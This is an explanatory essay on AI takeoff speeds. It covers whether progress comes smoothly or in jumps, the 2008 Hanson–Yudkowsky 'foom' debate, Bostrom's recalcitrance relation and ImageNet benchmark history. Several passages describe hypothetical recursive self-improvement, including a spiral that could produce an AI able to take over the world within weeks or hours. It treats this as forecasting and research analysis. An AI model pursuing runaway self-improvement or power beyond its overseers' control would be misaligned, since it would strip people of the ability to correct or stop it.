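# Machine-learning training and the expectation of smooth AI progress

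## The claim about training and expectations, and how it could be tested

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued since at least 2008 about how capability will grow during that period. Some expect it to rise gradually, with each system somewhat better than the last. Others expect a jump, in which one system or insight produces capability far beyond anything before it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog summary of one round of the argument, concludes that the more gradual a takeoff people expect, the less they need to get every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should build the capacity to steer governments and companies while it happens.

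Researchers' expectations about AI progress have tended to vary with their backgrounds. Many who came to AI safety from machine learning after about 2015 expected a continuous rise in capability, while many who had come earlier from mathematics, philosophy and the rationalist community (a network of writers that grew up around blogs on reasoning and decision-making) expected a jump. The published arguments also changed. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* included a sharp jump in capability, and that the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later argued for concern about AI without that premise.

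One explanation for the split is training. People who work in machine learning for years see many curves, most of which rise gradually. These curves give them a prior, which is an expectation they hold before looking at evidence on a particular question. They then rely on this prior to answer questions the curves don't cover, such as what happens when AI systems do most AI research themselves. On this account, the earlier entrants had seen few such curves and so hadn't formed this prior.

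Priors are worth examining because explicit argument has persuaded so few people. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, called the debate disappointing "in terms of anyone changing anyone else's mind", and it remains unresolved. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, the speaker said that his framework for thinking about AI's effects holds unless and until a discontinuity occurs, for instance through AI systems that improve themselves.

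### Jumps and speed

A discontinuity is a single step that delivers many years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures its size by extending the past trend and counting how many years the old rate would have taken to reach the new result. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) In computer chess, for example, a rating list shows a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years of earlier progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology. AI Impacts had verified around five, knew of several other likely ones, and had not finished looking.

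Progress without large jumps of this kind is called continuous. The word is not used in its calculus sense here, since Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that one can model even the most abrupt takeoff as a continuous function.

The speed of progress is separate from its smoothness. A capability score that starts at 1 and doubles every month reaches 4,096 after a year. The twelfth month adds more than the first eleven combined, but there is no jump, because each month brings the doubling that anyone extending the earlier curve would have predicted. A second score also starts at 1 but doubles once a year, reaching 32 after five years. A new method then multiplies it by 32 overnight, to 1,024, which is five years of progress at the old rate. Afterwards the score goes back to doubling yearly and reaches 4,096 at the end of the seventh year, six years later than the smooth curve.

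The older labels "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" conflate these two things. Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with "fast" meaning minutes to days and "slow" meaning decades or centuries. Christiano defined a slow takeoff by the pattern of successive doublings of the world economy. Others used "slow" to mean only that progress has no sudden jumps. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, distinguished these senses in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). By a slow takeoff he meant that a system twice as capable as a human would be followed by one three times as capable, then four, and he stressed that this was "not necessarily slow in calendar time". He would have been alarmed if AI stayed at twice human level for a few months and then suddenly reached ten thousand times.

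A smooth takeoff may even be faster than a sudden one. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that if progress is smooth, AI systems are already speeding up AI development along the way, whereas a sharp jump tends to mean that nobody seriously used AI for that purpose until near the end. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares a continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. It then introduces a forecast by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Most people would experience this continuous takeoff as sudden.

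Someone can expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and so speed up their own improvement, and still expect continuous progress. AI Impacts notes that this feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, though the difference might be hard to tell from the outside. A discontinuity would require something more, such as a threshold below which self-improvement dies out and above which it keeps accelerating.

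Applying the definition still requires judgement about how to extend the past trend and which quantity to plot. Somebody who drew a straight line through the first few months of the monthly doubling would soon see a discontinuity, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgement in extending trends. The choice of quantity matters too. The number of roller coasters in the world once went from zero to one, which taken literally is infinitely many years of progress in a day, and AI Impacts excludes such first appearances. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the sudden view, argues that progress may look gradual only in hindsight, once people know which quantity to graph. Some of the disagreement about continuity is therefore about which quantity to use.

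### What machine-learning researchers look at

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score programs. For example, it could contain 10,000 photographs, each with a correct label, and a program that labels 8,700 of them correctly would score 87%. Because the photographs stay the same, researchers can compare programs from different years. The best published score at a given time is called the state of the art, and a graph of that score over time shows a rising line.

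A loss plot shows a single system as it learns. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. On one common scale, the penalty is 1 if the model gave the actual next fragment a probability of one half, 2 if it gave a quarter, and 3 if it gave an eighth. The loss is the average penalty over a very large number of predictions. During training, it typically falls steeply at first and then slowly for a long time. The curve is smooth partly because the loss is an average, so a skill that affects one prediction in ten thousand can appear suddenly and barely change it. Researchers have also fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the way loss falls as models grow.

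Most of the papers a doctoral student reads are incremental. Each describes a change to one part of a known method and reports a gain of perhaps half a percentage point on a familiar benchmark. Some months later, another group changes another part. Few of these papers matter much alone, but someone who reads several hundred of them will see small gains add up to large ones.

Progress in efficiency can also look smooth. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking described measuring how much computation it takes to match AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the excitement about deep learning in 2012. The amount had halved every 16 months, and he thought later work put the halving time closer to 12 or 9 months. All of these rates are fast, and a steady rate of halving is easy to extrapolate.

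None of these curves extends past the point where AI systems take over the research. Predicting how takeoff will behave from how benchmarks behave therefore requires assuming that the same kind of process will continue to produce the curves. A large part of the open question is whether people with this training notice that assumption and how they support it.

### The two groups

The earlier entrants are people who worked on AI risk before deep learning, the method behind nearly all current systems. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, presents Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the central figures of this period. In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he moved the discussion towards mathematics and decision theory. In the following sections, ML-trained researchers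 are people whose doctoral or early research was in machine learning.

Some careers are hard to classify by training. *Diary of a Doomer* is the memoir of someone who worried about AI risk and then began a doctorate just as AI safety was establishing itself as a research area within machine learning. The memoir could be counted in either group. Observers sometimes divide people by institution instead. Astral Codex Ten describes a conflict between a school at Open Philanthropy, which expects the rise of AI to be gradual and perhaps survivable, and a school at MIRI, which expects it to be sudden and catastrophic. People at the same institution share colleagues, reading and funding as well as whatever they studied, so their shared expectations may not come from training alone.

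### Rival explanations

At least three other things could produce the same split. The evidence may have pointed to continuity, and the people closest to it may have noticed first. People who already expected steady progress may have chosen machine learning, while those who expected a single decisive insight chose mathematics or philosophy. Or colleagues and employers may have rewarded the moderate view and made the other view embarrassing to hold.

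There is some testimony for that last possibility, though on a related question. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a *New Scientist* column, a researcher with ten years in the field asks why more experts do not speak up about the danger of human extinction, and concludes that the main reasons are cultural and historical, beginning with earlier waves of hype that came to nothing. Researchers who remember that hype could plausibly have been sceptical of talk of sudden jumps as well, but the column does not establish that they were.

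An early attempt to chart experience against expectation shows how hard these explanations are to separate. Reducing Suffering's *Predictions of AGI Takeoff Speed vs. Years Worked in Commercial Software* (2014), by the essayist Brian Tomasik, plots about two dozen forecasters. He wanted to distinguish people who build real systems from people who analyse AI mathematically or philosophically, and he used years in commercial software as a rough but objective proxy. Matt Mahoney, with 30 years in software, and Ramez Naam, with 13 at Microsoft, were among those who expected a gradual takeoff, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom had little or no such experience.

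But some exceptions weaken the pattern. Christiano, then a graduate student, thought rapid and discontinuous developments very unlikely, while Bill Gates, whom Tomasik credits with about 20 years of experience, broadly agreed with Bostrom. Tomasik also notes that those who expected a hard takeoff were generally younger, belonged to different organisations and admired elegant mathematics more than messy, complex systems. Any of these differences could explain the pattern in the graph that seems to come from experience. He warns that he picked people whose views he happened to know, and his "hard" and "soft" categories combine how fast progress is with whether it comes in jumps. Even a perfect correlation would not show who was right, since long experience can narrow a person's view as well as inform it.

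### Four tests

The most direct test is to ask people with different training the same question at the same time. The field changed so quickly that an essay from 2008 and an interview from 2019 differ in the evidence available as well as in the author's education. The wording also matters because "slow takeoff" has two meanings. If the groups give the same answers, that would be evidence against the training explanation. If their answers differ, training could be the reason, but so could selection or social reward. Asking students before their doctorates and again afterwards would be a better test, since selection alone predicts that their answers won't change.

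Asking people why they expect smooth progress helps with a different part of the problem. Someone who cites how AI has advanced in their own experience fits the claim, while someone who cites economic history does not, or at least not obviously. But people often misjudge where their expectations came from. Research experience is also evidence about AI progress, so citing it also fits the rival explanation that the facts led people to expect continuity. Whether they can explain why the pattern should continue beyond the range they have observed is more revealing.

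It also matters whether people without machine-learning training expect smooth progress, because if many do, the training cannot be the only source of that view. AI Impacts considers a jump near AGI unlikely mainly because jumps are rare across technologies in general, and also because it finds the arguments that AI is special unconvincing. A person could follow that reasoning without any training in machine learning.

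Finally, some people with the training reject the view, or at least the habit of mind behind it. Jacob Steinhardt, who entered machine learning in 2011, writes in *More Is Different for AI* that most researchers in his field significantly underrate philosophy. In a comment on his *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he puts the field's default when making predictions at about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy. He considers that balance unjustifiable and would advocate something closer to half and half. His report is some evidence for the claim, since he describes the habit from inside the field, but his own case shows that a person can spend a decade in machine learning and come to distrust the habit.

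## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the case for a sudden jump

The case for a sudden jump is much older than modern machine-learning benchmarks. Most accounts begin with the British statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

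The argument doesn't show how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build, but Good did make one guess about the size of the improvement. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for the factor of two, but the guess matters because it implies that human-level machines and machines far beyond human level are very close together.

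In his paper, Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Its designers would find the right settings by successive approximation. Good therefore expected gradual progress up to the first such machine and an explosion afterwards, and his argument doesn't require a jump before that point.

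### Folding the graph in on itself

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this explosion on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated it again live in 2011, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Haggstrom (2013) describes the scenario Yudkowsky gave more weight to as a spiral of self-improvement that might take only weeks or even hours to produce an AI able to take over the world.

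Yudkowsky taught himself and attended neither high school nor university. His posts describe both natural selection and human thought as optimization processes, which find rare, good designs among a huge number of possible ones. Natural selection produces better animals, but those animals almost never improve how natural selection works. The few exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, mark epochs in the history of life. People likewise produce better tools and science, while the human brain stays much the same.

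In both cases, a nearly fixed process turned out products that kept improving because each one made others possible. Yudkowsky thought that the process would no longer be fixed once an AI could rewrite its own code, because the AI could then produce a better version of the process itself. He described this as folding the graph of past progress in on itself. A weak AI would gain nothing from this ability, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being free to redesign its own brain, but a strong enough AI would follow a curve unlike any earlier one.

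This is also an argument against extending trends. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law, the steady doubling in the power of computer chips. Kurzweil had kept the line at the same slope past the point where a cheap computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky objected that human engineers produce the doublings, so faster engineers should produce them sooner. If the engineers ran on the chips, the first doubling might take 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. He didn't believe those numbers, but he did believe that research should speed up considerably once researchers can reinvest its results in their own thinking.

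### The nuclear pile

A feedback loop can grow or die out, and Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show how small a difference may decide which happens. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, releasing more neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Starting from one neutron, there are k neutrons after one generation, k² after two, and kⁿ after n.

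Suppose one pile has k = 0.999 and another has k = 1.001. After 100 generations, the first has about 0.90 times its starting activity and the second about 1.11 times, so an observer might see little difference. After 10,000 generations, the first has about 0.00005 times its starting activity and the second about 22,000 times. A 0.2% difference in k has led to a ratio of nearly 500 million. Adding uranium bricks one at a time would raise k in small, regular steps, most of which would change nothing dramatic.

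Enrico Fermi's team crossed the threshold in Chicago in December 1942, with k at 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down after 28 minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, as the fission products decay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 28 minutes of growth would have taken under a second and a half. Yudkowsky compares the immediate neutrons to improvements an AI could make at once by rewriting its code or renting more computers. Improvements that must wait for a new chip factory are more like the delayed neutrons.

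Fermi knew roughly when the nuclear pile would become self-sustaining because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky remarks that if Fermi had relied on the graph of past activity, he would have put students in Chicago in danger. Yudkowsky adds that he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. But the example shows that a process can have a threshold that is hard to predict from its earlier output. Whether AI has one depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

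He sketches three answers. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one, and each gain in ability takes exponentially more effort than the last, so self-improvement soon dwindles. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one, as it is for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above one and reinvestment is quick. He expected any particular self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to break through, with only a narrow range in between where it would make slow, steady progress.

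That expectation makes the view difficult to test in advance, because both sides would predict smooth progress if every AI so far is below the threshold. Yudkowsky could have made the view easier to test by stating where the threshold lies, but he called the minimum conditions for an explosion a great open uncertainty. He was also unsure how long it would take to get from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence, and thought it might be months or years, or days or seconds.

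### Chimpanzees, humans and a compact core

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. Humans have about four times the cortical volume of chimpanzees, but far more than four times the effect on the world. The fossil record also does not suggest that each advance was harder than the one before. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

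Yudkowsky next considers brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little to the animal, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Instead, the brains of human ancestors grew. Yudkowsky infers that better mental "software" made additional brain tissue more valuable, so the returns on intelligence can't have been falling off sharply. He concedes that very little can be inferred from this about how large the returns were.

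Astral Codex Ten points out that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each involved roughly a fourfold increase in neurons. The first step made little difference, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. On this reading, many increases in the size of an AI system might have unremarkable results before one produced a large jump in ability.

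This argument has at least two problems. About seven million years of intermediate species separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, and some of those species had some of the abilities that distinguish humans from chimpanzees. *Homo erectus* probably had language but not mathematics, and it spread over most of the Old World. Astral Codex Ten answers with a deliberately strained comparison in which 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, so seven million years correspond to only about one year.

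The other problem is that some of humans' advantage over chimpanzees may be a one-time gain from culture, which began when humans started passing knowledge on to their children. Yudkowsky lists how to divide the credit between culture and individual intelligence as one of the questions to work out. The answer matters for any forecast because a machine that already learns from human writing might not repeat that gain.

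The chimpanzee comparison leads easily to the idea that intelligence has a compact core, a fairly small set of principles that makes a mind good at many things. Humans can do physics, chemistry and metallurgy, but a few million years is not long enough for natural selection to add separate machinery for each, and none of these subjects existed while it was working. Natural selection also has no foresight and works by random mutation and recombination, so producing a human mind can't require a very sophisticated designer. If a core exists, researchers might find it, and AI might stay narrow until they do. Yudkowsky still held this view in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), where he spoke of a core that generalizes widely. Shah discussed a related belief in 2019 under the name "realism about rationality".

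The evolutionary argument limits how clever the search had to be, but not how long it had to run. Yudkowsky cited an estimate that natural selection went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before it reached humans. He also thought an explosion could begin without anyone discovering the core, either with a population of self-modifying programs or with someone applying an unprecedented amount of computing power to methods that already worked tolerably well.

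### Bostrom's relation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had also studied physics and computational neuroscience, put the disagreement into a single relation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence requires. If both stay constant, intelligence rises at a constant rate. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance doubles that rate.

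Once the system does the design work itself, optimization power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, for example in inverse proportion to its intelligence, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months. If recalcitrance instead rises exactly in step with intelligence, growth becomes linear again, and if it rises faster than that, progress slows even as the system becomes more capable.

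Bostrom thought a fast takeoff more likely than a slow one. One of his reasons resembles the compact core. If the field lacked a single insight while everything else improved, recalcitrance could collapse once somebody found it, and an AI could go from below human level to far above it with little in between. But someone who expects continuous progress can also accept Bostrom's relation and hold that recalcitrance changes gradually. Exponential growth isn't a discontinuity, so a jump would need a sudden change in one of the relation's two terms. Bostrom based his view of how those terms would behave on reasoning about hardware, software and missing insights, and had no measurements of recalcitrance near human level.

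### Hanson's case for gradual progress

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. But he doubted that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

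Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and repeat this in private until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By Hanson's account, the project should have been a nearly ideal case for runaway improvement, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

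Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed some decisive idea. He doubted that even seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much. Useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, a small team that finds one important principle will still lack most of what it needs.

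Sharing also limits how far one group can get ahead. Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices. He also listed conditions that narrow it, such as information leaks, common standards and the need to buy inputs from others. The earliest form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, while farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky partly accepted the point. He said human ancestors pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements couldn't cross between the species, whereas China can import Australian technology. He still leaned towards expecting a single project to pull ahead, but the faster progress of open-source chess programs had moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view.

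Hanson's third argument came from long-run economic history. He saw periods of steady growth separated by rare transitions to faster growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. If the pattern continued, the next transition would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to every month, compared with roughly every 15 years now.

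Hanson expected the growth rate of the whole economy to change abruptly, with little warning. His view was gradual in that he expected many firms to share in the growth, with no single machine leaping ahead of everyone else. He also expected software copies of human brains to arrive before hand-coded AI. Astral Codex Ten observes that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes that part of his forecast look less likely.

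Hanson also questioned Yudkowsky's account of history. If changes to the optimization process itself matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, yet the three transitions seem to have raised them by similar amounts. Yudkowsky had also given an important role to writing and scientific thinking, but Hanson answered that few early farmers could write and that writing did little for farming. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which became possible only once the economy was large enough. This is a fair objection to the history, though Yudkowsky could reply that none of those transitions let a mind redesign itself.

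The debate rested on a disagreement about method. Hanson wanted to use concepts that had already worked on familiar cases, and he distrusted new ones invented for a distant and unfamiliar event. Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique from economics. Robert Lucas had warned in the 1970s that an observed relation between inflation and unemployment would shift once the central bank changed its policy, because the relation depended on what people expected the bank to do. Growth curves that depend on human researchers might likewise shift when the researchers change. Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who reasons from past cases picks different ones. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and a third person chose prophecies of a new world, which have so far always failed.

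### What training explains on each side

Before becoming an economist, Hanson trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, including work at NASA on Bayesian classification that would now count as machine learning. He could therefore be counted among the ML-trained researchers, but he did not argue from that experience. By his own account, he relied most on the work of people who study economic growth. He made his case four years before AlexNet and long before anyone had fitted scaling laws to language models, so the view that AI progress would be gradual and widely shared did not originate with deep learning, though deep learning may have affected people's expectations later.

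A broader version of the training explanation is still possible. Economists who study growth also spend years looking at long, mostly steady curves, and they may acquire a similar prior. In a short post on the debate, a blogger at the economics site Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralized way. The blogger was more sceptical than Hanson that superintelligence was plausible at all, arguing in part that observation teaches more about the world than imagination does. But one economist and one blog post are weak evidence, and Hanson may have moved into economics because he already liked this way of reasoning.

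The best testimony for an effect of professional training comes from Yudkowsky. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. Yudkowsky wrote that this surprised him, because he had never thought that his view should produce numbers, and that it "seemed like something only an economist would try to do". The two men expected different things from a theory of AI progress, and Yudkowsky connected the difference to Hanson's profession.

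The jump view may likewise come from an education in proofs and thought experiments. Good was a mathematician, and Gizmodo calls his paragraph "a simple and elegant proof". Bostrom was a philosopher. Yudkowsky's example of minds that think a million times faster than people is the kind of thought experiment philosophers often use. People used to such arguments may well accept a conclusion that no past trend supports, if each step seems sound.

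But Good was also a working statistician who expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn from experience, and Yudkowsky had no formal education that could have given him the habit. Yudkowsky also knew the trends. When he was younger, he extrapolated Moore's law to the date when computers would match the brain, but he gave this up when he decided that the amount of hardware needed would depend on the algorithms. His 2013 paper discusses the chess program Deep Rybka 3, which had a rating of about 3,200, some 500 points above that of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. Deep Rybka 3 ran on about a fifth of the computing power, and he took this as evidence that better algorithms can matter more than better hardware. He rejected extending the trends past the point where AI does the research, and one can assess his stated reason without knowing about his education. Hanson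 had studied physics and philosophy, two subjects full of derivations and thought experiments, and he still thought Yudkowsky's scenario had less than one chance in a hundred.

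## ImageNet and how leaderboards produce smooth curves

While Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about an intelligence explosion in late 2008, many machine-learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes a Princeton lecture that autumn which made the subject seem like a backwater. Researchers had moved on to methods with more elegant mathematics. Also at Princeton, Fei-Fei Li's team was collecting photographs for ImageNet, the dataset that would bring neural networks back. ImageNet also became a benchmark, and many students in the 2010s learned from it what progress looks like.

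### The routine

By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 photographs in 21,841 categories. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the yearly contest they ran on part of it from 2010. All the teams could train their programs on the same 1.2 million photographs, which people had sorted into 1,000 categories. The teams then ran their programs on a separate set of photographs and submitted the answers. The organisers kept the correct labels for this test set secret, announced the scores at the end and invited entrants to a workshop to discuss them.

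The main score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matched the label. A photograph of a dog on a sofa might be labeled only with the dog's breed, so a program that guessed "sofa" first and the breed second would still be right.

Researchers also used the photographs outside the contest. A typical paper included a table of earlier scores, with the new record in bold. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) found that the main machine-learning conferences gradually came to require a record score for acceptance instead of theoretical novelty, though a record was not enough by itself. Doctoral students who want to publish there therefore learn through practice to choose a benchmark, look up the record, change something and see whether the score improves.

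### Where the routine came from

Koch and Peterson used 45 interviews, archives and a database of 90,000 papers to trace the routine to American military funding in the 1980s, when speech recognition had a bad reputation. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had written in 1969 that the field attracted money much as schemes for extracting gold from the sea did. In 1985, Allen Sears, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, proposed a competition that would show the agency what it was getting for its money. Each group would test its system on new recordings. The group with the most accurate system would win the grant, and every group would have to share its methods.

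DARPA held the first competition in 1987 between two systems. A team at Carnegie Mellon entered a program based on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical model of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical model beat the rule-based program easily. Scoring the systems with one crude number settled a dispute that had gone on for years.

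Some researchers disliked being graded. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, told Koch and Peterson that a colleague had compared it to "being in first grade again". But Liberman noticed that people who had objected were soon testing their own systems as often as they could. In *State-of-the-Art*, a commentary on benchmark culture, Campolo (2025) quotes him calling these cycles of training and testing "addictive".

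The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) dates the first widely used machine-learning benchmarks to the late 1980s and describes the reuse of one dataset by many groups as a new idea. This reuse went against the usual statistical advice to lock a test set away. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet.

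Students can learn this routine and still believe that jumps happen. According to Koch and Peterson, researchers read small gains on a leaderboard as what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the steady work within an accepted framework, and a large leap as the sign of a major innovation. Campolo emphasizes the steady gains, suggesting that benchmarking "smooths discontinuities" and encourages people to expect present patterns to continue. This is very close to the claim that training teaches people to expect smoothness, but he presents it as a hypothesis and did not ask any researchers what they expect.

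### Eight years of results

The table gives the winning top-5 error for each year of the contest. The scores up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones come from ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview*. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded scores.

| Year | Winning error | Fall in percentage points | Fall relative to the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
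| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 17% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 23% |

The organisers changed some of the categories in 2011 and 2012, so the first two comparisons are approximate. For scale, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* cites a person who labelled test photographs with an error rate of 5.1%. The 2015 winner, a network called ResNet, had a lower error rate.

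Whether this looks smooth depends on which column you read. In percentage points, the fall in 2012 is nearly twice as large as any other, but as a share of the remaining errors, it is smaller than the falls of 2014 and 2015. In the text of their 2014 paper, the organisers call 2012 a turning point, but in the caption to the graph of winning scores they describe "a steady reduction of error every year".

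A student who learns the history from a table that skips years can easily miss the jump. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has a similar table, but only for 2010, 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2017. With 2011 left out, the error falls by 11.8 points in the first two years and by 9.7 in the next two, so progress looks fairly even. There is no reason to think that anyone chose the years for this effect.

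### A jump that brought people into the field

Three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet and entered it under the team name SuperVision. The next-best team in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's, so without AlexNet the contest's best result would not have improved that year.

Other researchers noticed AlexNet. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014, compared with 21 in its first three years combined. The vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks, as AlexNet had. In Koch and Peterson's database, the rate of neural network papers rises sharply in 2013, while research on rival methods stagnates. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), says that deep learning had carried a stigma and that only striking results on a benchmark people understood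 began to change minds.

Many of the ML-trained researchers who later expected smooth progress had joined a field that grew because of a jump. This counts against the training explanation, though perhaps not decisively. A student who began a doctorate in 2013 knew AlexNet as recent history but watched the later records arrive one at a time. If people form their expectations mostly from what they work on every day, the later records could have influenced that student more than AlexNet did.

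In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020), AI Impacts checked whether AlexNet was a discontinuity. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and by 9.4 in 2012. At the 2011 rate, the 2012 drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts thought the raw error was a poor measure, because reducing it from 50% to 49% is probably easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. AlexNet was four years ahead when measured by the logarithm of the error, and six years ahead when measured by one divided by the error. All three results are below the ten years that AI Impacts was looking for.

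This is weak evidence for continuity. The earlier trend consists of two years of results, and AI Impacts calls its shape entirely ambiguous. The choice of measure also matters. The raw error was falling by 2.4 points a year and can't go below zero, so even a program that labelled every photograph correctly in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years ahead of the trend. No result could have been ten years ahead on that measure. If progress is measured as one divided by the error, an error rate of about 13% would have been enough to put a program ten years ahead.

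The whole field also sped up after AlexNet. The winning error had fallen by 9% in the year before it, and it fell by between 29% and 46% in each of the three years after it. AlexNet's own improvement was equal to a few years of progress at the old rate, but measuring that one step doesn't capture the speedup that followed.

Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet's design as nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, so the improvement did not come from a new theory. The main difference was size. LeNet had about 10,000 parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), while AlexNet had 60 million, which its makers could train because they used graphics chips. Someone plotting the size of trainable networks might have expected large gains at some point, but most people were plotting error rates, and few could have known in 2011 that size was the better quantity to follow. This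 fits well with Yudkowsky's complaint that people learn what to graph only in hindsight.

### What makes the curve smooth

Some of the smoothness comes from how researchers work and how they draw the graph. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that the ImageNet curve looked smooth even though only about ten advances seemed to account for most of the progress. If each had produced its full effect at once, the curve should have had visible steps. He attributes the smoothness partly to growing computing power and partly to researchers' habit of aiming just past the record.

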